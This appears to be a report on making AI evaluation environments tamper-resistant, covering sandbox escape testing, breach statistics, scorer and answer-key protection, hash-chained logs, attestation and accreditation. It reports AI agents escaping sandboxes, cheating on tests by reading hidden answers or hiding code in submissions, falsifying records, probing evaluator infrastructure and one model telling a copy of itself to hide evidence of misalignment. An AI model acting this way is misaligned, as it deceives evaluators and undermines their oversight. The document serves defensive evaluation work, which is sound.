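The list of permitted paths therefore has to include every service the agent can connect to and everything that service can reach. For the repair agent, the list would begin with the package server and the faulty web service's database. It would also include the route that returns the agent's output to the evaluation software, any folder that two containers share, and any port that staff use to log in.

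Some routes to the internet bypass the sandbox. Many model providers offer a web search tool that runs on their own computers, where the sandbox's network rules have no effect. METR advises testers to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access. AISI similarly warns that custom tools and scorers in Inspect run in the main evaluation process and may reach the internet even if the agent's container is offline.

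A good list would have drawn attention to OpenAI's package server, and someone might then have asked whether agents could leave files there for one another. But a list can't reveal a connection that exists by mistake or show whether the software on a listed server is sound.

### Comparing the running machines with the description

Comparing the actual settings with the written ones should reveal mistaken connections. The two can differ in Inspect, for example. If a tester supplies no Docker configuration, Inspect generates one that cuts off the network. If the tester supplies one, perhaps only to set a memory limit, it completely replaces Inspect's version, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default. The tester then has to add the line that turns the network off. Someone who remembers that Inspect sandboxes are offline by default could wrongly assume that this one is too.

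The timing of the comparison matters because other software may alter a configuration after the tester has written it. Hawk checks the final specification of every container when the cluster is about to create it, after any automatic changes. METR assumes that code in a task can bypass every earlier check, including those in the program that runs the evaluation, and keeps those checks only because they give honest users quicker error messages. At its strict level, Hawk stops a run if it can't apply one of the controls, instead of starting with a weaker sandbox.

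The software inside the sandbox can also change, because a container image's name can refer to a different image after its publisher releases an update. AISI recommends that testers who want to control these changes identify images by a cryptographic fingerprint.

An environment can have the correct settings and still run on vulnerable software. Inspect checks that the installed version of Docker has the features it needs, but not that anyone has applied the security updates. Settings that match the plan can also be unsafe if the plan itself is flawed. According to its current documentation, Hawk doesn't automatically validate the configuration before a cyber evaluation or try to break out of the sandbox. METR tells users to generate the final settings and read the permitted addresses themselves.

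### Probing each path from inside

Probing tests isolation by attempting actions that it should block. In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) at UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, published 51 Python tests that imitate malicious code in an evaluation environment. The tests target the scoring stage, when an evaluation often executes code that a model has written. The researchers tried them on an installation of Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems.

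| What the tests attempt | Number | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Read information about the system | 10 | 7 succeeded, including reading the environment variables |
| Explore directories | 6 | Succeeded within the container |
| Read file ownership, permissions and attributes | 3 | Succeeded |
| Change files, their contents or their permissions | 17 | Write access in two system directories only |
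| Communicate with the outside | 8 | All failed |
| Damage or take over the system | 7 | All failed |

The most useful result came from the environment variables, which are settings that any program in the container can read. They included keys and internet addresses, which prompted a review of whether the container needed them. Most of the other information was specific to the container and offered little help in escaping. When the researchers ran the communication tests directly on a research laptop, every test succeeded, as did the attempts to restart the laptop or shut it down. Rabin and colleagues remark that researchers under deadline pressure sometimes run model-written code on a laptop like this.

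The laptop results also show that the communication tests work. Rabin and colleagues recorded "denied" whenever a test failed to return the expected result, whatever the reason, so a buggy test would make a sandbox look secure. Running each test on an open machine first guards against this.

Several of the results are inferences, because the researchers checked whether the agent's account had permission to overwrite critical files instead of overwriting them, and used harmless substitutes for operations such as filling the disk. A permission check can't reveal a flaw that lets a program act without permission.

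Probes can also raise false alarms. Inside gVisor, some interfaces appear dangerously open because gVisor imitates them, but using them never affects the host. In one of Hawk's network arrangements, the proxy accepts every connection before trying the destination, so a scan from inside shows every port as open. METR advises scoring escape tests by whether the agent reached the host, regardless of how exposed the sandbox looks. For the repair agent's network, testers could place their own server outside the boundary and check whether the probe's request reaches it.

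Fixed probes are easy enough to repeat before every campaign, and one of them would have caught Anthropic's open connection. They would have shown that OpenAI's package server was reachable, as intended, but could not have found the unknown flaw.

### Letting a capable adversary try

Unlike a script, an adversary can follow up on what it finds. The adversary may be a team of security testers or a model instructed to escape. However, research on models as adversaries often measures the model rather than the environment. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes benchmarks that test whether a model can break out or will run risky code, whereas SandboxEval tests the environment. A high score on an escape benchmark doesn't show whether a particular laboratory's sandbox holds.

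*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which language models acted as the adversary and tried to escape from 18 containers. The containers had known kinds of flaw, from careless settings to kernel vulnerabilities. Each ran inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities, so that a successful escape would do no harm. To succeed, a model had to read a file that was in the virtual machine but out of reach from the container. In the first round, the leading models escaped reliably through common configuration mistakes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at the third of five difficulty levels, and no model succeeded at the top two.

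A laboratory can use this method by planting a flaw in a copy of its own environment. If the adversary misses the planted flaw, its failure to escape from the original is very weak evidence that the isolation holds.

Effort varies between models too. GPT-5.2 stopped issuing commands before its budget ran out in 92 per cent of its failed attempts, while Opus 4.5 never gave up early. If a model declines to attack, the sandbox goes untested, but the record looks the same as if the model had tried everything. The adversary should also know how the environment works. When Marchand and colleagues told Opus 4.5 which flaw was present, its success on hard tasks roughly doubled, although GPT-5 gained little except at small budgets. Reports of such tests should state how strong the adversary was. Security evaluators already have attack-potential ratings for this purpose.

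An adversary can find routes that nobody listed. While Marchand and colleagues were developing the benchmark, models found four unintended ways to the file, including default login details that the designers had left in the virtual machine. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* treats this as a sign that gaps appear easily even when security-conscious teams design the set-up.

The benchmark covers only escapes from a container to its host. It excludes escapes from the virtual machine and attempts to persuade staff, so it can't show that the outer barrier would stop the same model. It also assumes a flaw is present, so a high score doesn't mean that models can escape from a well-configured container with up-to-date software. Marchand and colleagues still recommend treating ordinary containers as insufficient by default, and they cite UK government guidance that makes a virtual machine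 the minimum. AISI's *SandboxBench* tests more layers, with eight challenges on escape, three on getting data past network filters, and four on finding planted credentials.

A single escape shows that a sandbox's isolation does not hold. If the adversary fails to escape, the laboratory has to decide, partly by calculation, how much reassurance that provides.

### How little a clean record proves

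Let *p* be the probability of a breach in one run, and assume for the moment that runs are independent and equally risky. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the highest risk that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1 per cent per run. The true risk may be far lower, but these runs don't rule out 1 per cent, and at that rate another 300 runs would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one breach.

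Small risks also add up over a large campaign. If each run has a risk *p* of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in *N* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. At a risk of 0.01 per cent per run, a campaign of 10,000 runs has a 63 per cent chance of at least one breach. A campaign of that size is realistic, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack.

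If the laboratory wants to keep the risk for the whole 10,000-run campaign under 5 per cent, the risk per run must be below about 0.0005 per cent, or 5 in a million. Demonstrating this with clean rehearsals alone would take about 584,000 of them, or roughly 58 for every real run. This ratio is the same for a campaign of any size.

No laboratory will do half a million test runs, so most of the confidence in the isolation has to come from the design. If the sandbox has no network card, testers can establish that by inspection, without needing all those runs to argue that the agent can't use one. They still have to consider the other paths out of the sandbox.

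The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every breach, but Anthropic's January breach went unnoticed for about seven months. If the monitors catch only a fraction *d* of breaches, the bound rises to about 3/(*dn*). With monitors that catch half, 300 apparently clean runs leave a risk of up to 2 per cent.

### Why the runs are not independent

The assumption of independence fails first because the runs share an environment. If a misconfiguration is present, every run has it, and repeating the same task three hundred times mostly tests whether the agent behaves as it did before. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks with 10 repeats each. Statisticians commonly approximate the effective number of independent runs as

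300 / (1 + 9*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between repeats of a task. With *r* = 0.5 there are about 55 effective runs, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to about 5.5 per cent. If repeats always turn out alike, there are only 30, and the bound is about 10 per cent. The clean record can't help the laboratory choose *r*, because outcomes that never vary contain no information about which of them vary together. It has to assume a value and defend it.

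Runs can also change the conditions for later runs. At OpenAI and in AISI's 122 runs, agents used what earlier agents had left behind. Breaches that spread this way come in clusters, so a laboratory might see none for weeks and then several in a day. A long clean period is therefore weaker evidence than the formula implies. Restoring the containers and every shared service between runs would make the runs more independent.

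Runs also differ in how much testing they provide. Marchand and colleagues found that success rates rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in the budget. They warn that finding no escape at one budget doesn't rule out a vulnerability. Three hundred short runs are therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a long one. Crashes can also cut runs short. In later tests with larger budgets, the sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Claude Mythos Preview's failed attempts. Across the models in those tests, the median crash came 11 per cent of the way through the transcript. Marchand and colleagues reasonably score a crash as a failure to escape, since it would attract attention in practice. But someone testing a sandbox should not count it as a full clean run, because nobody knows what the agent would have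 done next.

### Why the bound does not carry over to a stronger model

A breach probability applies only to a particular agent in a particular environment. If a flaw takes more skill to exploit than the tested model has, that model's risk of escaping through it is zero, and a million clean runs would estimate that risk correctly. But those runs would not bound the risk for a model that has the skill.

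Results on the escape benchmark changed in this way within about two months. None of the first set of models had solved a task at the two hardest levels. Mythos Preview then solved every task at least once in five attempts. It also had a budget of 100 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the model, but the cause doesn't matter when judging the sandbox, because the flaws had been there throughout.

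A sandbox that withstands a newer model may not withstand an older one. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27 per cent of its attempts on the same benchmark, compared with 50 per cent for the older GPT-5. A laboratory that tested its sandbox only against GPT-5.2 would have recorded fewer successful attempts than one that used GPT-5, even if both sandboxes had the same flaws.

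## Protecting scores, answer keys and records

Even when the agent can't escape the sandbox, the scorer may accept a solution that doesn't work, or the agent may be able to read the answers or write to the files from which the testers take the score. In June 2026, METR could not get a usable measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model exploited weaknesses like these.

### One model, three time horizons

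METR rates a model by its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR set GPT-5.6 more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its performance by exploiting a bug in the environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

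| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The way cheating attempts are counted can determine whether tasks of a given length fall within a model's horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, succeeding honestly in three, cheating in four and failing in three. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 30 per cent, which puts the tasks beyond the horizon. Counting them as successes gives 70 per cent, which is well within it. Leaving them out gives three in six, or 50 per cent, which is exactly at the horizon.

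Each of the three treatments has a drawback. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody observed. Counting it as a success treats finding a leak as equivalent to writing the software. Excluding the cheats left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend, and from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. The conclusion may well be right, but an independent test should not need the developer's own numbers. OpenAI also had to approve METR's text before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

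GPT-5.4 had caused a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for that model fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from cheating.

### How often agents cheat

Published rates are hard to compare because some researchers count attempts and others count only successes, and they may divide by the number of runs, tasks or passes.

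CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched evaluation logs in 2025 and found that models rarely cheated successfully but tried to far more often. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can repair real faults in open-source software. Across 498 of its tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests five times without a proper repair, and OpenAI's o3 twice copied from a newer version of the code. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found three solutions online. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench challenge, but none guessed correctly.

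AISI ran an automated monitor over its own hacking tests and found that every model it examined had attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the rates as lower bounds, because the monitor can miss cases, and reports no clear trend with capability. One agent, given a task that a configuration error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and failed.

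Benchmarks designed to provoke cheating also give mixed results. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found cheating rates from zero, for two Claude models, to 13.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found much more cheating on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. They also found that cheating generally became rarer as models solved more problems, but could not rule out that it had moved to harder tasks.

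*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates. The team, at the data company Scale AI, audited 3,810 runs that had passed their tests on five benchmarks. It confirmed a violation only when there was evidence that the agent had bypassed the task, had done so knowingly, and had affected or meant to affect the grade. The table shows the results for SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark where the rates varied most.

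| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11 per cent |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 per cent |

A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, and the task then drops out of the comparison. This explains only a small part of the fall in cheating among the newest models, because Fable 5 had cheated on 24 (67 per cent) of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. A more serious problem is that Luo and colleagues used runs with different settings. Some agents may have had easier access to the internet or to the project's history than others, so the fall is not good evidence that the newer models are more honest.

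### Scoring out of the agent's reach

For the agent that repairs a web service, the simplest protection is to wait until it has finished, copy its code to a clean machine and run the checks there. SWE-bench Verified typically provides similar protection by restoring the original test files before scoring. CAISI found five models that had edited those files, but none benefited from doing so.

But the scorer still has to run the agent's code, so that code may be able to interfere. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited this by hiding code in its submissions. The program that decides whether a run passes should run separately from the submitted code, under an account that code can't use. To test the repaired service, the deciding program could send requests from another machine, as a customer would.

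Feedback from the scorer also needs limits. Luo and colleagues describe a task that disclosed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent invented a constant that made its output begin with the same six characters, and passed. An agent that can read the scoring program knows even more about what to aim for. In 2025 METR found that o3 cheated in 30.4 per cent of runs on one of its task suites and 0.7 per cent on another, and suggested that a visible scoring function might partly explain the difference.

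Separation doesn't help if the scorer checks the wrong thing. CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit a specified vulnerability in a server, but its scorer looked only for the effect, such as a server that stops responding. Several models produced the effect by other means. GPT-4o, for example, overloaded the server. CAISI rewrote the instructions to say that such attempts would fail. Where rule-breaking is common, it suggests adding a language model that reads each transcript and fails the runs that broke the rules. Evaluators can also add checks that the agent never sees, which would help to catch a web service that answers only the requests its author expected.

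Testers can search for these weaknesses before an agent does. Luo and colleagues cite an auditing tool, BenchJack, that got almost perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the intended tasks. Another project found ways to cheat on 16 per cent of 1,968 tasks using only the task descriptions. Its repairs to one benchmark cut the success rate of its attacks from 62 per cent to zero. It used a separate agent to confirm that honest solutions still passed.

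### Keeping the answers elsewhere

Benchmarks based on real software repairs tend to contain their own answers. The designers usually copy a project with its whole history and set it back to a date before the repair, but the later versions can remain in the copy. On SWE-bench Pro, agents got most of their unearned passes by reading the official repair in this history. In its copy of Cybench, CAISI found a solution in a settings file that agents could open.

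Many answers are also on the public internet. CAISI has decided to run its coding tests offline and to limit internet access in its hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. Answers stored in a private account elsewhere are safer but still exposed if an agent escapes the test environment, as the theft of benchmark files from Hugging Face showed.

Blocking a known cheat does not guarantee that the protected information is out of reach. Luo and colleagues repaired one task by deleting the official solution from the project's history, and the agent's recorded cheat no longer worked when they repeated it. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the same environment, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. Luo and colleagues therefore distinguish closing a route, which means that the recorded cheat fails, from closing the channel, which means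 that no new attempt reaches the protected information by any path.

After the team removed the second copy, none of its eight new attempts reached the information. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because if agents had still been finding the copy one time in seven, all eight attempts would have been clean about 29 per cent of the time. The removal itself is a better reason for confidence, although the team was presumably just as confident after its first repair.

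A repair also has to change something the software uses. In one task, the identifier of the official solution also appeared in a settings field that the test software ignored, so editing that field would have had no effect. A repaired task may turn out to be very hard. When Luo and colleagues cut the internet connection for a robot-modelling task, only one of the new attempts, by Fable 5, passed.

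Agents look for answers even in environments that contain none. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 difficult tasks with no network, no later versions of the code and no permission to change anything. Nearly every model still searched for the answer at some point. The searches usually began after an honest attempt had stalled and were concentrated in the hardest tasks. Gui believes that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked their answers. This is plausible, but the behaviour of finished models can't show how they acquired the habit. Some of what Gui counts as searching, such as looking through installed software, could also be honest work. A laboratory that overlooks a copy of the answers should expect agents to look for it.

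### Records that reveal changes

The agent may also falsify the record of what it did, as some agents did in the OpenAI incident. A laboratory can make this harder by using a logger outside the sandbox to record events in append-only storage, where entries can be added but not changed or deleted.

Linking the entries makes it possible to detect changes even if somebody gets around that restriction. The method uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, any change to the text gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with a given hash. Each entry's hash covers both its own text and the hash of the entry before:

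*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, textₙ)

Here is a three-entry log for the repair test, with invented hashes of four characters (real ones typically have 64):

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received the agent's code | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Check 9 of 12: fail | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Final result: fail | b94a | 20d7 |

Suppose an intruder changes "fail" to "pass" in entry 2. The new text gives a different hash, say 5e83, but entries 2 and 3 both still contain b94a, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will notice. The intruder can replace b94a with 5e83 in both entries, but entry 3 now has a different previous hash, so its own hash changes too, perhaps to e6f0. In a longer log, the intruder would also have to update the hashes in every later entry.

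An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can do this, and the altered log will be consistent. Only somebody who has kept the original final hash, 20d7, can tell that the log has changed. Deleting entry 3 would also leave a valid chain of two entries. The laboratory should therefore regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside its control, such as the client. The client needs only the hash, so the log can stay confidential.

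Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code, links its versions in the same way. Gui explains that each saved version includes the hash of the one before. This doesn't stop a user from making a branch name point to an entirely different chain, so a laboratory that keeps its records in git still needs an outside copy of the latest hash.

A hash chain also cannot ensure that an entry was true when it was first written. If the scorer records a false pass, or the agent writes a false account of its own work during the run, the entry still gets a valid hash. To find these entries, someone has to compare the log with what the agent did.

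### Reading the transcripts

This comparison takes a lot of reading. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts and says many transcripts from its automated tests run to dozens of pages. The review also looked for refusals and faulty tools, which can make a score too low.

Reviewers have to look at the agent's actions. Asking the agent whether it cheated would be quicker, but AISI found this unreliable. Models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough either, because it often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

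CAISI uses language models for the first reading. It began with deliberately oversensitive instructions, such as to flag every internet search, and narrowed them after people had checked the results. It also gives the reviewing models the intended solution, examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, and whether the run passed. Several models review each run, because a single reviewer sometimes misses cheating or flags a legitimate run.

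Luo and colleagues add an adversarial step. A program first marks suspicious actions, and a language model then classifies the run. A second model reviews the run without seeing that verdict. If the first model classifies the pass as legitimate, the second tries to establish a violation. If the first classifies it as unearned, the second tests whether the evidence holds up. A third model decides where the two disagree. Disagreements led to changes in 7.9 per cent of the verdicts.

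The evidence that this works is encouraging but thin. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them (87 per cent). But most of the runs fell into one category, so two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 83 per cent of the time. When the researchers also separated deliberate cheating from other unearned passes, they agreed on 31 runs, and the automated verdicts matched all 31. By the calculation used earlier for clean runs, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9 per cent. It also excludes the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge.

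A more basic weakness of transcript review is that a transcript in which a model successfully conceals cheating looks the same as an honest one. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in them, but it can't rule out cheating that its reviewers missed. METR wrote that it would become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection. In one incident that OpenAI reported to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A fall from 68 per cent to zero between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is therefore hard to interpret, even apart from the difference in settings.

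Reviewers who find cheating must decide how to score it. METR published the result under each scoring method, and other laboratories should do the same when the choice of method substantially changes the result.

### The run manifest

CAISI had been giving its agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified when it learned from other evaluators' transcripts that those evaluators ran the benchmark offline. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify which setup was correct. A run manifest would have made the difference obvious.

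OpenAI's playbook recommends that a report state the claim under test, the nature of the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods used to get the best performance out of the model, and the checks on validity. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian innovation department's series with other members of the international network, similarly asks for enough information that readers can understand and trust the result. An environment that has to withstand tampering needs a few more entries. For the repair test, the whole manifest might look like this:

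| Field | What it records in the repair test |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can repair faults of this kind, given a stated budget |
| System under test | Model version, reasoning setting, instructions, tools, and which safety filters were off |
| Tasks | Version and hash of the set of faults |
| Sandbox | Hashes of the container images, network rules, and every service the agent could reach |
| Permissions | Folders the agent could write to, and credentials it held |
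| Scorer | Version, hash, location, and any feedback it gave the agent |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time and number of attempts |
| Review | Monitors in use, share of transcripts read, and treatment of cheating |
| Approvals | Who approved the run, and any exceptions they allowed |
| Log | Final hash, and who outside the laboratory holds a copy |

Before the run starts, the laboratory should complete the manifest, except for the review results and the final hash, and make it the first entry in the log. Otherwise somebody could decide how to treat cheating after seeing which treatment gives the better score. Some fields, such as the list of services, may be too sensitive to publish, but an assessor can still read them.

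### Remote attestation

A manifest is the laboratory's own statement, and a reader may want independent evidence that the machine really loaded the software on the list. Remote attestation can provide it. The technique uses a secure enclave, a protected environment whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

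1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each processor and publishes certificates, which let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine one.
2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software takes the hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the lowest-level code up to the application.
3. The processor signs a report that contains these hashes. The report also includes a random number chosen by the person checking, to prove that it is new, and a key for an encrypted connection that ends inside this particular enclave.
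4. The person checking verifies the signature and compares each hash with the expected value.
5. If every value matches, that person sends the confidential data through the encrypted connection.

Ideally, the source code is public and anyone who builds it gets an identical program, whose hash serves as the expected value. Otherwise, a matching hash shows only that the machine is running the same unknown software as before. Users also have to trust the manufacturer's secret numbers and the processor's closed code, and assume that the manufacturer doesn't conspire with the company that owns the machine.

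### The clean room and Google DeepMind's pilot

Attestation can help when an outside evaluator and a developer each have something to protect. If the evaluator sends test questions to the developer's servers, the developer can see them, and they may end up in the training data of a later model. The developer could instead hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, but would then risk losing its most valuable property. Some tests need the weights because looking inside a model can reveal dangerous abilities that its answers don't, as Tlaie and Farrell argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025).

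In a verifiable clean room, both sides put their material into an enclave that runs only a computation they have both approved. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report a trial that the think tank Pour Demain ran on their company's platform, with a model of about 744 billion parameters. The enclave made tests of the model's internals 33 to 38 per cent slower. According to the paper, the usual slowdown in ordinary use is 5 to 7 per cent, and the extra came mainly from the way the inspection tool makes the model run. These are a vendor's figures, but even a 38 per cent slowdown would be acceptable for an occasional audit.

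On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model, run with four partners (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content in the local context. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software that coordinated the two sides. OpenMined had tried the idea with AISI and Anthropic in 2024, but only with a public model and public data, according to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

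Trask and colleagues set out a seven-step procedure. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, while the evaluator prepares its questions and its own code. One of them starts and pays for the enclave, which gives that party no special power except to switch it off. Both sides then request the signed report and check the hashes. If their programs must work closely together, they can exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions. Next, each side uploads its real material and code, with secret passages blacked out. Before approving the other side's code, each receives confirmation that the blacked-out passages use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they have agreed should have it.

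Trask and colleagues disclose several ways the pilot fell short of this description. Rewriting Google's code to use only public functions was too much work, so neither inspection nor the agreed list covered all of the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this gap. Outsiders could not rebuild one layer of the software to reproduce its hash, because the build process uses Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

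Google therefore owned the model, the cloud and the service that verified the enclave. The usual reassurance that a cloud company has no reason to conspire against its customer is weaker when the company also owns the model under test. None of this suggests that Google looked at the questions, but AVERI still relied partly on Google's good conduct, so the claim of "cryptographic guarantees" is too strong. Trask and colleagues plan to address these points in later work.

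### What attestation leaves unproved

Even a flawless attestation would show only which software the machine loaded. A badly written scorer's hash will still match if it is the version both sides approved. Attestation of OpenAI's package server would have confirmed that it was running the expected software, which contained the unknown flaw. In the pilot, AVERI's staff judged the model's answers, and a hash cannot be used to check their judgement.

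Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also help with testing models for hacking ability. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its weights, its sandbox or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. This seems optimistic, because in the process they describe, each layer hashes the next as it loads. An agent that exploits a flaw in a running program could therefore change that program's behaviour without changing any hash in the report. Detecting this would require measuring the software throughout the run, while ignoring the many files that a repair agent is supposed to change.

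Another limitation is that an enclave keeps the machine's owner from looking in or interfering, whereas the agent's commands would run inside it. If the scorer and the log are in the same enclave, the hardware does not separate them from the agent, so the laboratory still needs a sandbox around the agent and a scorer that the agent cannot reach.

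## How accreditation works, from standard to certificate

A run manifest or a signed hash lets an outsider check one test run, but many people who rely on a score will never check a run themselves. Accreditation serves those people. Laboratories that test drinking water, concrete and electrical goods have used it for decades, under standards that were not written with AI agents in mind.

### Who checks whom

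The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the main standards, but they don't accredit or certify anybody. Other organisations do that, and each type has to meet its own standard.

| Organisation | What it does | Standard it has to meet | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body, such as UKAS or ANAB | Judges whether laboratories and certifiers are competent | ISO/IEC 17011 | Other accreditation bodies, by peer review |
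| Testing laboratory | Measures something and reports the result | ISO/IEC 17025 | An accreditation body |
| Product certifier | States that a product, process or service meets requirements | ISO/IEC 17065 | An accreditation body |
| Management-system certifier | States that an organisation's procedures meet requirements | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | An accreditation body |

These standards are general. ISO/IEC 17025 applies both to laboratories that test concrete and to laboratories that test toys, and it doesn't specify how strong concrete should be. The details come from a test method or a scheme, which is a set of rules for assessing one kind of thing. A standards document on schemes for AI systems, available from the Bureau of Indian Standards, has chapters on a scheme's purpose, the roles of the people involved, the object to be assessed, the requirements, the assessment activities, appeals,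 and the use of certificates.

A scheme for accrediting evaluation environments could assess a sandbox product, one installed configuration of it, or everything the laboratory does. If it assesses only the product, the certificate doesn't cover, for example, a package server that the laboratory later connects to the sandbox.

### An assessment from start to finish

To become accredited, the laboratory that runs the web-service repair test would apply with a proposed scope, such as "success rate of coding agents at repairing seeded faults in web services, by in-house method 12". ISO/IEC 17025 allows the laboratory to claim conformity only for the activities it has listed. The accreditation body would then have to decide whether it has assessors who understand the work. Finding them could be hard, since many of the people who know how agents escape from sandboxes work for AI developers or for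 the laboratories that would be applying.

The assessors read the laboratory's procedures, then visit to interview staff, watch a test, and trace some finished reports back through the records. If the laboratory has published a score of 80 per cent, they might ask for the manifests, transcripts and scoring logs from five of the runs behind it. They might find that the written procedure forbids all network access but the manifests list a package server. This is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement, and the laboratory has to find the cause, correct it and supply evidence of the correction.

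People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to grant accreditation, and for how much of the proposed scope. The accreditation body publishes the result, keeps the laboratory under surveillance and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

Product certification works similarly. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the certifier evaluates the product, and someone who wasn't involved in the evaluation decides whether to certify it. Any testing must meet the applicable requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, so a certifier often relies on an accredited laboratory.

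The assessors see a few days of work and a handful of reports, and they judge the laboratory largely by its own method. If that method doesn't mention tampering, a laboratory that follows it may pass unless an assessor objects that the method is unfit for its purpose. The clauses of ISO/IEC 17025 determine whether an assessor has grounds to object.

### ISO/IEC 17025 applied to a test environment

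The clause numbers below come from the 2017 edition. The right-hand column shows how an assessor could apply each clause to the repair test. The standard doesn't mention sandboxes or agents.

| Clause | Requirement in brief | Possible application |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 Facilities | Control access, prevent contamination and interference, separate incompatible activities | Enforced network rules, and no storage shared between runs |
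| 6.6 External products and services | Confirm before use that whatever a supplier provides meets the laboratory's requirements | A probe for internet access in a rented environment |
| 7.2 Methods | Validate methods that the laboratory has developed or modified | Evidence that a pass means a working service |
| 7.4 Test items | Identify each item and protect it from damage, loss and contamination | Confirmation of the exact model version, and protection of its weights |
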